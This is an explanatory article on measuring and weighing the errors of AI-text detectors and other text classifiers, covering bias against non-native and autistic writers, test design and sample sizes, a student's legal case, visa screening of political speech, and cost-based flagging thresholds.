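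Smirnov disputes that detectors are biased against non-native writers. In Smirnov's tests, detectors could separate learners' English from machine text quite well, even without training on learners' writing, but they kept flagging formal native prose. Correcting the grammar of learners' essays raised their machine score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that detectors flagged edited essays less often, but both results fit the idea that predictability matters, because unusual vocabulary makes a text less predictable and correct grammar makes it more so.

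Companies that sell detectors also dispute the bias. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) report that Turnitin responded to Liang and colleagues by saying its detector treated non-native writers significantly worse only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Independent tests support the more general claim that commercial detectors have improved. Jabarian and Imas found that an open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human text, while Pangram's error rate was close to zero. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

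Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing that 99 people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Neither this test nor that of Jabarian and Imas was designed to compare native and non-native writers, so a low overall rate is encouraging but doesn't show whether detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often.

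Even a very low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives the company's false positive rate on academic essays as 0.004%. If some group wrote one in every thousand essays, Pangram could wrongly flag 4% of that group's essays and nobody else's, and its overall rate would still be 0.004%. There is no evidence that it does this, but only a separate test on the group could rule it out.

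### Autistic writers

Some autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI and suspect that their writing style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley tested this by running the detector OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2 on 59,947 Reddit posts, each by a different user. The posts came from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

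Posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often. The researchers therefore kept only posts longer than 300 words and cut each one to exactly 300, which left 33,216 posts. The detector still wrongly flagged 1.7% of the posts from autism forums, compared with 1.2% of the others. That difference of about five false flags per thousand posts is far smaller than the one in the study of TOEFL essays, but it was still significant in a statistical model that accounted for several features of the writing.

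Predictability does not explain this gap. If anything, the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others, and they varied just as much in sentence length. A developer who tested only groups known for predictable writing would have had no reason to suspect a problem with these posts.

The labels are uncertain because parents and other relatives post in autism forums, and many autistic people, some without a diagnosis, post in general ones. Mixing the groups would normally make a real difference look smaller, and Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is wider. But the forums also differ in subject, and some recent posts may actually contain machine text. The researchers tested only one old detector, so their result is a good reason to test newer detectors on autistic writers but doesn't show how those detectors would perform.

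### Human texts that have been altered

People rarely submit text exactly as they first typed it. They may run it through a grammar checker or a translator, or paste it from a program that adds invisible formatting characters. Tests of detectors usually alter only the machine-written texts, as a cheat might, and leave the human ones untouched. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing detectors, does this to avoid distorting the human texts unnecessarily.

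Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both human and machine texts. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two standard test collections. One was RAID, which Kirichenko describes as holding six million machine texts from eleven models in eight subject areas. For each of nine detectors, Shill and Nandi set the threshold to flag 1% of one half of the unaltered human texts and confirmed that it flagged about 1% of the other half. They then applied the same alterations to the human and machine texts without changing the thresholds.

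Inserting invisible zero-width characters had the largest effect. A simple predictability detector went from flagging 1% of human texts in RAID to 98%, and Binoculars rose to 62%. On the other benchmark, two detectors flagged every human text. The usual kind of test, which alters only the machine texts, would have counted this as an improvement, because the simple detector then ranked a machine text above a human one 99.6% of the time, up from 75%. When both were altered, the figure was 58%, because the detector was mostly picking up the invisible characters. Across both benchmarks, 31 combinations of detector and alteration showed a significant gain in the usual test, and none of those gains remained when the human texts were altered the same way.

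This fault is easy to repair: deleting the invisible characters before scoring brought the simple detector's false positive rate back to 1%. Other alterations can't be removed this way. When Shill and Nandi used human texts that a program had translated into another language and back, the detector RADAR flagged 37% of them. Someone who drafts in their first language and uses a translator could also be flagged. The flag would be partly right, because a program produced the final wording, but it could easily be misread as evidence that the person didn't write the original.

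Error rates also depend on the length of the text. RADAR caught 74% of machine-written texts when they were 50 words long, up from 24% for longer ones, but it also flagged 61% of the short human-written texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught fewer short machine-written texts but kept its false positive rate at 1%, which is a much better way to fail if a flag leads to an accusation.

### Designing a test for each group

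The developer first names the groups, starting from the people the classifier will judge. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) provide a useful initial list in *BAID*, which has 208,166 pairs of human and machine texts covering 41 groups, defined by such things as race, disability, dialect, age, school grade and whether the writer was learning English. It is hard to turn their results into false positive rates, because they say they scored only the human texts but report precision, which can't be calculated without machine texts.

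Broad groups may need dividing. *Who Writes What* (2025) studied how authors' attributes affect detectors, mostly in texts by Asian learners of English, so its results may not hold for a Spanish or Nigerian writer. The list should also include kinds of writing, such as lab reports or cover letters, because a group's usual tasks may matter more than its members' identity. Smirnov found that a simple measure of how closely a group's writing resembles machine text could predict almost exactly which of seven groups a detector would flag most. A developer could use this measure to decide which groups to test first, although it might miss a group like the autistic writers.

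The next step is to collect texts that people certainly wrote, preferably one from each author. These should reach the detector in the same way as real submissions, with the same formatting and typical length. In Kirichenko's collection, a text's source alone was enough to separate human from machine almost perfectly, so a detector could have scored well without learning anything about style. The labels need checking too. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labeled as human in one prepared test set from the second benchmark, DetectRL, were machine-written.

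The developer then fixes the threshold, the minimum text length, and whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag, all before looking at any results. Otherwise the developer could easily keep adjusting the settings until every group looks fine. If the detector does badly on one group and the developer changes the threshold, the new threshold needs a test on fresh texts. Smirnov found that recalibrating a detector for formal student essays lowered the share it flagged from 68% to 42%, but that such adjustments could shift errors to another group.

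The developer should run every text through the detector both as written and after ordinary changes such as grammar correction. For each group, the developer should report the number of texts, the number flagged, and the range of true flagging rates consistent with those counts, alongside the share of machine texts caught. The developer should repeat the test whenever the detector is updated or used on different people, for example when a university begins using it on job applications.

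### How many texts to test

A detector that flags none of a group's texts may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With no errors in *n* texts, the true rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is under 1% takes about 300 texts from each group, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the test does produce false flags, it takes more:

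| False flags found | Highest likely rate | Texts to show under 1% | Texts to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

The developer has to choose the number of texts in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding texts after each false flag until the result looks good. Choosing more than the minimum is wise. A detector with a true false-flag rate of 0.5% would flag at least one of 300 texts about 78% of the time, so the test would usually fail to show that the rate is under 1%.

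Many published tests are too small to support the rates they report. Li and colleagues report how much machine text 26 detectors catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but their test set had only 200 texts, about half of them human. One false flag among 100 human texts is already a rate of 1%, and even zero false flags would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. The smallest groups in BAID have 184 and 52 pairs of texts. Even with no false flags, those groups could only show that the true rate is below about 1.6% and 6%, respectively.

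Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 passages, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.6%. But that limit assumes that the texts are independent, and each author supplied about five. If a detector tends to flag either all of someone's writing or none of it, the test effectively has 99 cases, one per author, and the limit rises to about 3%. The right limit is probably between the two.

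Comparing two groups' error rates takes far more text than checking each rate against a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the Reddit posts, 1.7% versus 1.2%, a developer would need about 9,000 posts from each group. For a small group, showing that the error rate is acceptably low may be more realistic than showing that it is the same as everyone else's.

### Writing that is hard to collect

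The simplest way to be sure that a person wrote a text is to use one from before ChatGPT, as Epoch AI and Park and colleagues did. Such texts become less representative every year, as subjects and habits change and new students arrive. They can also make a detector's rate of false accusations look too low, because it may have trained on the same texts and learned to label them human. Or they can make the rate look too high, because the language model behind the detector may have memorised them, which makes them look as predictable as machine-written text.

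For recent text, a developer could ask people to write under supervision, without access to AI. The developer would then know who wrote each text, but a timed essay in an exam room isn't much like coursework that took a week. Kirichenko's results suggest that such differences can change the scores. Recording each keystroke while people work at home would be closer to normal conditions, but it is intrusive, and someone could still retype an AI-generated answer.

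For some groups, collecting the texts is dangerous, because a labeled collection that helps protect a group from false flags can also be used to train a program to find its members. Chambers and Kelley kept their Reddit data private, although it contained no usernames, because they feared malicious use. They mention two researchers who trained a program to recognise autistic people from their tweets and later deleted the program and the data over ethical concerns, including the lack of consent.

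Collecting test texts is most dangerous for dissidents. Texts by three hundred different anonymous critics would be very useful to the government they criticise, especially since authorship attribution works much better with a prepared database. Nobody appears to have published a test of detectors on such writing. Signed articles by exiled journalists are safer to use, but professional journalism differs from the hurried posts of someone in hiding. A developer could instead give the detector to an organisation that dissidents already trust, which would run it on its own computers and report only how many texts it checked and how many it flagged. But the organisation would still have to gather the texts in one place, where a burglary or a court order could expose them.

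A developer should test an authorship attribution program on a sample of all the people whose accounts it will search. Most are ordinary users, who can be sampled safely. The test should include many searches in which the true author is not among the candidates. Where testing a group is too dangerous, the developer can make the program give no result, as Turnitin's does for text in Kazakh. This works for a language because software can recognise it, but dissidents are harder to recognise because they often try to write like everybody else.

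## Finding out what a flag costs the person flagged

A developer can use an error rate to estimate how many people a classifier will wrongly flag, but not what will happen to them. A spam filter's mistake may only delay an email, while a student wrongly flagged by a fake-text detector may lose a degree. A flag on a foreign student's political posts can lead to arrest even if the classifier was right. So the developer has to find out what the people who receive the flags will do with them.

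Better accuracy reduces only one of the three kinds of harm, false flags. It can help expose more dissidents and lead more people to misread correct flags. A more sensitive detector would pick up light, permitted editing more often, and a teacher who trusts the detector's reputation has less reason to ask the student what happened.

How much a flag harms the person flagged depends largely on how severe the consequences are, whether anyone can undo them, whether the person can see and answer the evidence, and whether the classifier keeps flagging the same people.

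### A student accused on a detector's score

Court records describe one accusation in unusual detail. In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay that he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. The professor gave it zero and reported him for using AI, because Turnitin's detector had scored it at 100%. The official penalty was a plagiarism workshop, which Newby had to attend within 30 days to register for classes. A second alleged offence could have meant expulsion, so his parents hired a lawyer, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

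Newby had little chance to answer the evidence. A student accused of ordinary plagiarism can compare the essay with the source it supposedly copied, but a detector's score of 100% comes with no source to check. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer still recorded a violation. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

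In January 2026, fourteen months after the accusation, a state judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other detectors, and let one official decide both the case and the appeal. Marber ruled only on the evidence and the procedure, although CBS News reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. The decision doesn't settle who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin's detector is.

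The kind of harm in this case is unclear. The professor's report said Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar or generate text, but Newby denied using it to write the essay. If he used it for corrections, the detector may have picked up real machine editing that the professor misread. If he didn't, the flag was false. Newby said his disabilities and tutoring had shaped his style, according to Newsday.

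Other students can't count on courts to reject detector evidence. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths*, from a website that tracks these cases, reports that the student lost in the one federal ruling, and that students who win do so because the procedures were unfair. Winning may not undo all the damage either. No court can restore the fourteen months Newby lost, and Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* quotes a warning from Liang and colleagues that an accusation harms a student's reputation even if the university later withdraws it. They did not measure this harm, but it is plausible.

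Some universities have decided that the risk is too high. Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, and at Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Enago, a company that sells editing services to academics, made that estimate and also lists Pittsburgh, Michigan State, Northwestern and Texas among the universities that made similar decisions. Others kept the detector, as Adelphi had when Newby submitted his essay.

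### When permitted help looks like cheating

A teacher who allows AI for correcting grammar but not for writing needs to tell the two apart. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text watermarks could do this. False flags on unaided writing are easy to control with watermarks, because a person writing alone would match the watermark's pattern of word choices only by chance. Watermarks are therefore a good way to study how flags are misread, separately from false flags.

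Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used 8,884 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers and 385 essays by native speakers. An earlier abstract by Xie, in *Silent Discrimination*, described 1,500 TOEFL essays and three levels of AI help. The later study had seven levels, from correcting only spelling and grammar to expanding a student's text into a complete essay. Two small language models edited the text and added the watermark.

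The watermark detector returns a *p*-value, the probability that a text written entirely by a person would match the watermark at least as well as the text being tested. A cutoff of *p* < 0.05 flagged 4% of the unedited essays and 25.5% of those in which the model had corrected only the grammar. Most of the flags on the corrected essays would be correct, since the model did edit the text, but readers could easily take them to mean that the model wrote the essay.

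Xie and colleagues suggest comparing each new essay with essays that received the permitted help, instead of with purely human writing. The teacher takes *n* past essays, has a model make the permitted edits, and counts the number *k* whose watermark is at least as strong as the new essay's. The adjusted value is

adjusted *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

and the teacher flags the new essay only if this is 0.05 or less. Suppose there are 99 past essays. If two of them have a watermark at least as strong, the adjusted value is 0.03 and the teacher flags the new essay. If twenty do, it is 0.21 and the student hears nothing. As long as the new essay comes from the same kind of students and assignment as the old ones, a student who kept to the rules has at most a 5% chance of a flag.

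In simulations where only grammar correction was allowed, the method needed 30 past essays to catch nearly all the essays that the model had expanded. It caught fewer than half of those in which the model had tidied awkward sentences as well as correcting grammar. That seems a sensible balance, because the students it missed had barely broken the rule.

Non-native speakers need separate attention because the model changes more of their writing when given the same instruction. This leaves a stronger watermark in their essays, which Xie had earlier called a "digital accent". OpenAI raised a related worry about stigma when it was considering its own watermark. With a comparison set of 385 essays by native speakers and only five by non-native speakers, the method flagged 12.7% of the non-native speakers' essays that had received only grammar corrections. Giving more weight to comparison essays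 that resembled the non-native speakers' lowered this to 6.4% or 9.7%, depending on the version of the correction.

Using only thirty essays by non-native speakers worked better than either correction. The false positive rate was 3.4%, and the method still caught 99.9% of the expanded essays. With fewer than 19 essays, the method can't flag anyone, because the adjusted value never falls below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of essays. A teacher would also have to decide which students count as non-native speakers and apply a different threshold to them, which many students would resent.

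This would be harder in real classrooms, because students go back and forth with AI as they write, whereas the researchers had a model edit each finished essay once. The past essays should also go through the model the students use, and a teacher rarely knows which one that is.

### Forty honest essays

Universities usually quote error rates per essay, but a student may submit 40 essays in the course of a degree. If the detector's false positive rate is 1% and its errors are independent, an honest student's chance of at least one false flag is

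1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The chance of two or more is about 6%, which matters a great deal where a second offence can mean expulsion. To keep the risk of any false flag over 40 essays down to 1%, the rate per essay would have to be about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. At the 0.004% that Pangram reports for academic essays, the risk would be about 0.16%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the same person writes all 40 essays. Suppose a university has 1,000 honest students, and that 50 of them write in a style that the detector flags 20% of the time. It never flags the other 950. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the results look very different:

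| Among 1,000 honest students | Independent errors | Errors tied to style |
|---|---|---|
| False flags in total | 400 | 400 |
| Students with at least one | 331 | 50 |
| Students with two or more | 61 | 50 |
| Students with three or more | 8 | 50 |
| Average per flagged student | 1.2 | 8 |

Fewer students face an accusation when errors are tied to style, but those who do face about eight each. They will also find it much harder to defend themselves, because a disciplinary panel is likely to treat each new flag as confirmation of the last. If errors are independent, the chance that the detector wrongly flags both of two essays is one in 10,000. For one of the 50 students, it is one in 25, so a second flag adds much less evidence than the panel may think.

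A second detector may not help much either. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven agreed in flagging 18, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. If the detectors had made their errors independently, at the same average rate, they would have agreed on at most about three. Agreement between detectors can therefore reflect a weakness they share.

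That result shows that errors cluster on the same texts, but not whether they follow a writer from one essay to the next. Most studies compare groups of writers, and Park and colleagues point out that such comparisons mix up language ability with subject matter, academic conventions and personal habits. To find out how often a detector repeatedly flags the same person, a developer would need several honest essays from each of many writers. Collecting one essay per writer is better for estimating the overall error rate but can't reveal repeated flags.

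### What undetected fakes cost

Honest students also lose out when nobody detects machine-written work. Suppose the ten best essays in a class win scholarships, and machines wrote three of the ten. Three honest students lose money and will probably never know why. A journal reviewer may spend an evening on a paper that its supposed author hasn't read, and a machine-written review may get an author's good paper rejected. Someone who chooses a restaurant from fake reviews loses less, but many more people do that.

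The losses from doing without a detector rarely lead to lawsuits, because the victims don't know they were harmed. A wrongly accused student, however, knows what happened and may have documents to prove it. Court cases and news reports therefore make the harm from detectors easier to see. A developer who counted only documented cases would be biased against release, though this doesn't show that the hidden losses are larger.

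Teachers without a detector will still suspect students. WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?* reports that teachers also look for supposed hallmarks of AI writing or follow their instincts. Newsday reports that Newby's accusers thought his essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student, which a teacher could have suspected without any software. Nobody knows the false positive rate of a teacher's hunch, and it may be worse than that of a good detector. A detector can also support the accused. Newby used two results in his defence, and the university's failure to consider them counted against it in court. However, a result of 0% is weak evidence of innocence if the detector misses a lot of machine text.

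The same flag can also do very little harm. An editor might use it to decide which submissions to read more closely, or a teacher might use it to start a conversation with a student about how they wrote an essay. In both cases, someone who has done nothing wrong can be cleared before any penalty.

### Screening visa holders' political speech

In March 2025 senior officials told Axios about "Catch and Revoke", a programme to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the United States designates as terrorist (*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, 2025). It included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The State Department told the Washington Examiner that people who support such organisations threaten national security. Mondaq's legal briefing *Catch and Revoke Program Takes Off* put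 the number of visas revoked under the programme at about 300.

Sworn testimony at a trial in Boston in July 2025, in a case brought by university professors, gave more detail. Three labour unions suing over the surveillance cite that testimony in UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026). According to the complaint, the Department of Homeland Security set up a "Tiger Team" of analysts, gave it the names of thousands of people, and had it search their online activity for views the government disliked. The analysts wrote reports on individuals, and the department sent some of these to the State Department, which could revoke visas. The report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home.

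The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a student, shows how a correct flag can be used unjustly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Official Confirms State Department Considered Statements Critical of Israel and US* reports that a senior State Department official admitted at trial that the memo on her visa highlighted an opinion article, which she had in fact written. Another official worried that the government might punish her without evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. The department revoked her visa anyway, and agents detained her. The deportation case ended after an immigration judge found that the government had not proved its grounds, but by then she had already been detained.

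It isn't clear that a classifier picked out Khan Suri, Öztürk or any of the other best-known targets. According to the testimony, analysts worked through names their superiors had given them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* adds that the reports on five students repeated unverified accusations from pro-Israel groups such as Canary Mission. The institute's lawyers represented the professors, so its summary is not neutral, but it lists the documents themselves. The unions allege that AI made surveillance on this scale possible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio refused to explain how the government identifies people, because "we're looking for more people".

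That secrecy also makes a flag hard to contest. Most visa holders will never see any report written about them. The report on Öztürk is dated 17 March 2025, and the court made it public ten months later.

There is no public measurement of how often the screening makes mistakes. According to Mondaq, critics say it may rely on crude keyword searches, and Just Security predicted that it would be too broad. Just Security also cites a 2017 audit, which found that the department had not measured whether six trial programmes worked, and a 2021 intelligence analysis, which found that collecting social media usernames added "no value" to immigration screening. These earlier government reviews are a reason to doubt the new programme, but they didn't test its AI.

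An error rate would mean little without a clear definition of what the program should flag. According to the unions' complaint, the official who approved the decision on Öztürk testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state", or calling for an arms embargo on it, could count as support for terrorism. He could not remember any concrete guidance on what counted as antisemitism. With a definition that broad, a program could be very accurate and still flag thousands of people for lawful criticism. All three harms are possible here. A keyword search might flag someone who quoted Hamas in order to condemn it, an official might misread a slogan about Palestinian freedom as support for Hamas, and a correctly identified critic might lose a visa.

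The number of people involved makes even rare errors serious. In August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". If a program checked each of them once with a 0.1% rate of wrongful flags, it would wrongly flag about 55,000 people, and repeated checks could add more. People can't easily opt out, because the department has told consular officers that a private account may be a sign of evasiveness.

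Many of the people harmed by flagging have never been flagged. The unions say that members have deleted accounts, given up leadership roles and stopped going to protests. Stanford University's student newspaper says in its lawsuit that writers on student visas avoided covering pro-Palestinian protests. A more accurate classifier would not reassure these people, because they fear being flagged correctly.

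Judges have so far mostly ruled against the government. Judge William Young, who heard the Boston case, found in September 2025 that the deportation policy violated the Constitution. He set the policy aside in January 2026, though an appeals court suspended an extra protection for members of the professors' group, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports. In August 2026 a California judge ruled for the Stanford newspaper, finding that the government could not use two provisions of immigration law to punish protected speech (*Judge deals blow to Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists*, The Straits Times, 2026). The unions' case challenges the online surveillance more directly. A New York judge refused to dismiss it on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions, but no court has yet tested the unions' claims about AI.

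## Weighing benefit against harm in numbers

In this invented example, two classifiers each have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. A university runs one on 10,000 essays, 20% of them machine-written. A security agency runs the other on 1,000,000 posts, 0.1% of which are the kind it is looking for.

| | Essays | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
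| Texts of the sought kind | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| True flags | 1,600 | 800 |
| False flags | 80 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 95% | 7% |

About one in 21 flagged essays is an honest student's work, while more than nine in ten flagged posts are innocent. The lower base rate among posts accounts for the whole difference in precision. The larger number of posts only increases how many people the errors affect.

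Even with a much better detector, most of the flagged posts would be false alarms. When Jabarian and Imas capped Pangram's false positive rate at 0.5%, it missed no more than 0.35% of the machine text from any of four language models. With those error rates, precision would be about 98% on the essays but only 17% on the posts. To reach 95% precision on the posts, a classifier that caught 80% of its targets could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent post in 24,000. Jabarian and Imas had 1,992 human passages, far too few to confirm a rate that low.

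Posts are also short, and an error rate measured on essays may not hold for them. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives a simple model in which a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long texts wrongly flags 12.2% of texts a quarter as long. At that rate the agency would get about 122,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. With real detectors, the rate can rise or fall on shorter texts. With thresholds set for a 5% rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token passages, while a simpler method flagged only 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average rate at 5%.

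A system that combines many clues can still flag innocent people. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 things about each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person matches each item by chance 0.5% of the time, which averages five matches per person. Matching 15 items chosen in advance would be practically impossible, but any 15 of the 1,000 are enough for a flag, so the system would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

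If members of a heavily watched minority matched by chance twice as often, the same calculation gives a false-alert rate of about 8% for its innocent members, some 370 times the rate for everyone else. Requiring 20 matches instead of 15 would cut the 226 false alerts to less than one, but more real targets would escape, and Pollanen's model doesn't estimate how many.

The table also leaves out cases where the detector correctly flags machine writing and someone mistakes the flag for proof of cheating. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged about 80% of the abstracts that a language model had only lightly edited, and moving its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 hardly changed this. Suppose it flagged essays at the same rate, and 3,000 of the 8,000 honest students had used AI for light editing that the university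 permits. The detector would flag 2,400 of their essays, along with 50 from students who had used no AI and 1,600 from students who had broken the rules. Nearly 99% of the flagged essays would contain some machine writing, but only about 40% would be cases of cheating.

### Equal error rates and unequal precision

Now suppose the university has two groups of students, and that machines wrote 20% of one group's essays and 2% of the other's. The detector has the same error rates for both groups, but its precision is 95% for the first and 62% for the second. A flagged student in the second group is therefore about eight times as likely to be innocent as one in the first.

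The developer could try to make flags equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that shows what this would take. With *b* for the base rate, it is

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

Raising the second group's precision to 95% at the same true positive rate would require lowering its false positive rate to about 0.08%. The detector would then wrongly flag honest students in the first group about 12 times as often as honest students in the second. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier can't have the same precision, false positive rate and true positive rate for both groups.

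Chouldechova wanted to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk scores were correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. According to the equation, if precision and true positive rates were equal across the groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The real gap was wider because the true positive rates also differed.

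Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Among people in each group who get a score of, say, 70%, 70% really are of the sought kind.
- People who are not of the sought kind get the same average score in both groups.
- People who are of the sought kind also get the same average score in both groups.

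All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a committee of teachers as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

Base rates can differ a lot between groups. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that in 2025, 69.3% of international applicants to an American master's program submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labeled as AI-written, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. The researchers found no evidence that GPTZero's false positive rate differed between the groups. If those shares were the true base rates, making flags equally reliable for both groups would mean wrongly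 flagging honest international applicants about 3.6 times as often as honest domestic ones.

Equal false positive rates seem fairer here, because an honest applicant's risk shouldn't depend on how many compatriots cheat. Because the base rates are so high, the illustrative detector's precision would also stay high in both groups, at about 99% for international applicants and 98% for domestic ones. The choice matters much more when cheating is rare in one of the groups.

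### How sure to be before flagging

Precision doesn't say whether a flag is worthwhile, because that also depends on what the flag leads to. Let *p* be the probability that a flag on a particular text would be right. Let *B* be the benefit of a true flag and *C* the cost of a false one, both compared with leaving the text alone. Flagging gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it does more good than harm on average when

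*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed fake, the probability that the text is fake should be above 19/20, or 95%, before anyone makes an accusation. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same rule from a table of how bad each kind of error is. The threshold can differ between uses even when the detector and the text are the same. A teacher who would only ask a student about an essay can act on much weaker evidence than a panel that might expel the student.

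Few people could say offhand how many missed fakes are as bad as one false accusation. They may find it easier to say how sure they would want to be before acting, and the ratio can be calculated from that. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same calculation, a dean who would open a disciplinary case only if the text were at least 95% likely to be fake treats a false accusation as 19 times as bad as a missed fake.

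Lawyers have argued about such ratios for centuries. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) cite Matthew Hale, who thought it better for five guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They also cite William Blackstone, who put the number at ten, and John Fortescue, who put it at twenty. If these ratios measure how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, conviction would require a probability of guilt of about 83%, 91% or 95%, respectively. An American judge made nearly the same conversion in 1978, matching 95% certainty with twenty guilty people going free. Yet courts have consistently refused to give juries a ratio like this as a definition of reasonable doubt.

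The ratios weigh errors and do not predict how many there will be. A university that counts a false accusation as 19 times worse than a missed fake has no reason to expect 19 missed fakes for each false accusation. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, points out that a 91% standard of proof can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty. The detector's ratio of errors also varies, even when its error rates stay the same. On the essays it misses 400 fakes and makes 80 false flags, a ratio of five to one. On the posts it misses 200 targets and makes 9,990 false flags.

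The weights also need to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a mistake in the cost table supplied with a well-known bank loan dataset. The table listed a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. A university would make a similar mistake if it counted each caught fake as a gain of 1 and each missed fake as a loss of 1. This would count the same benefit twice and lower the threshold from 95% to about 90%.

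A detector can meet the bar on average and still flag groups of essays it should leave alone. With a 19-to-1 weight, the 1,600 true flags on the essays count as 1,600 units of benefit and the 80 false ones as 1,520 units of harm, a net gain of only 80. Suppose a higher threshold gave 1,500 true flags and 40 false ones. The net gain would rise to 740, even though the detector caught fewer fakes. Of the 140 essays no longer flagged, 40 would be honest, so flags on that group were right only about 71% of the time, below the 95% needed to break even.

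To apply the rule to a single essay, the university needs a probability that fits its own students. Many detectors learn from collections in which half the texts are machine-written. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when only the base rate changes. The correction is simplest in odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds

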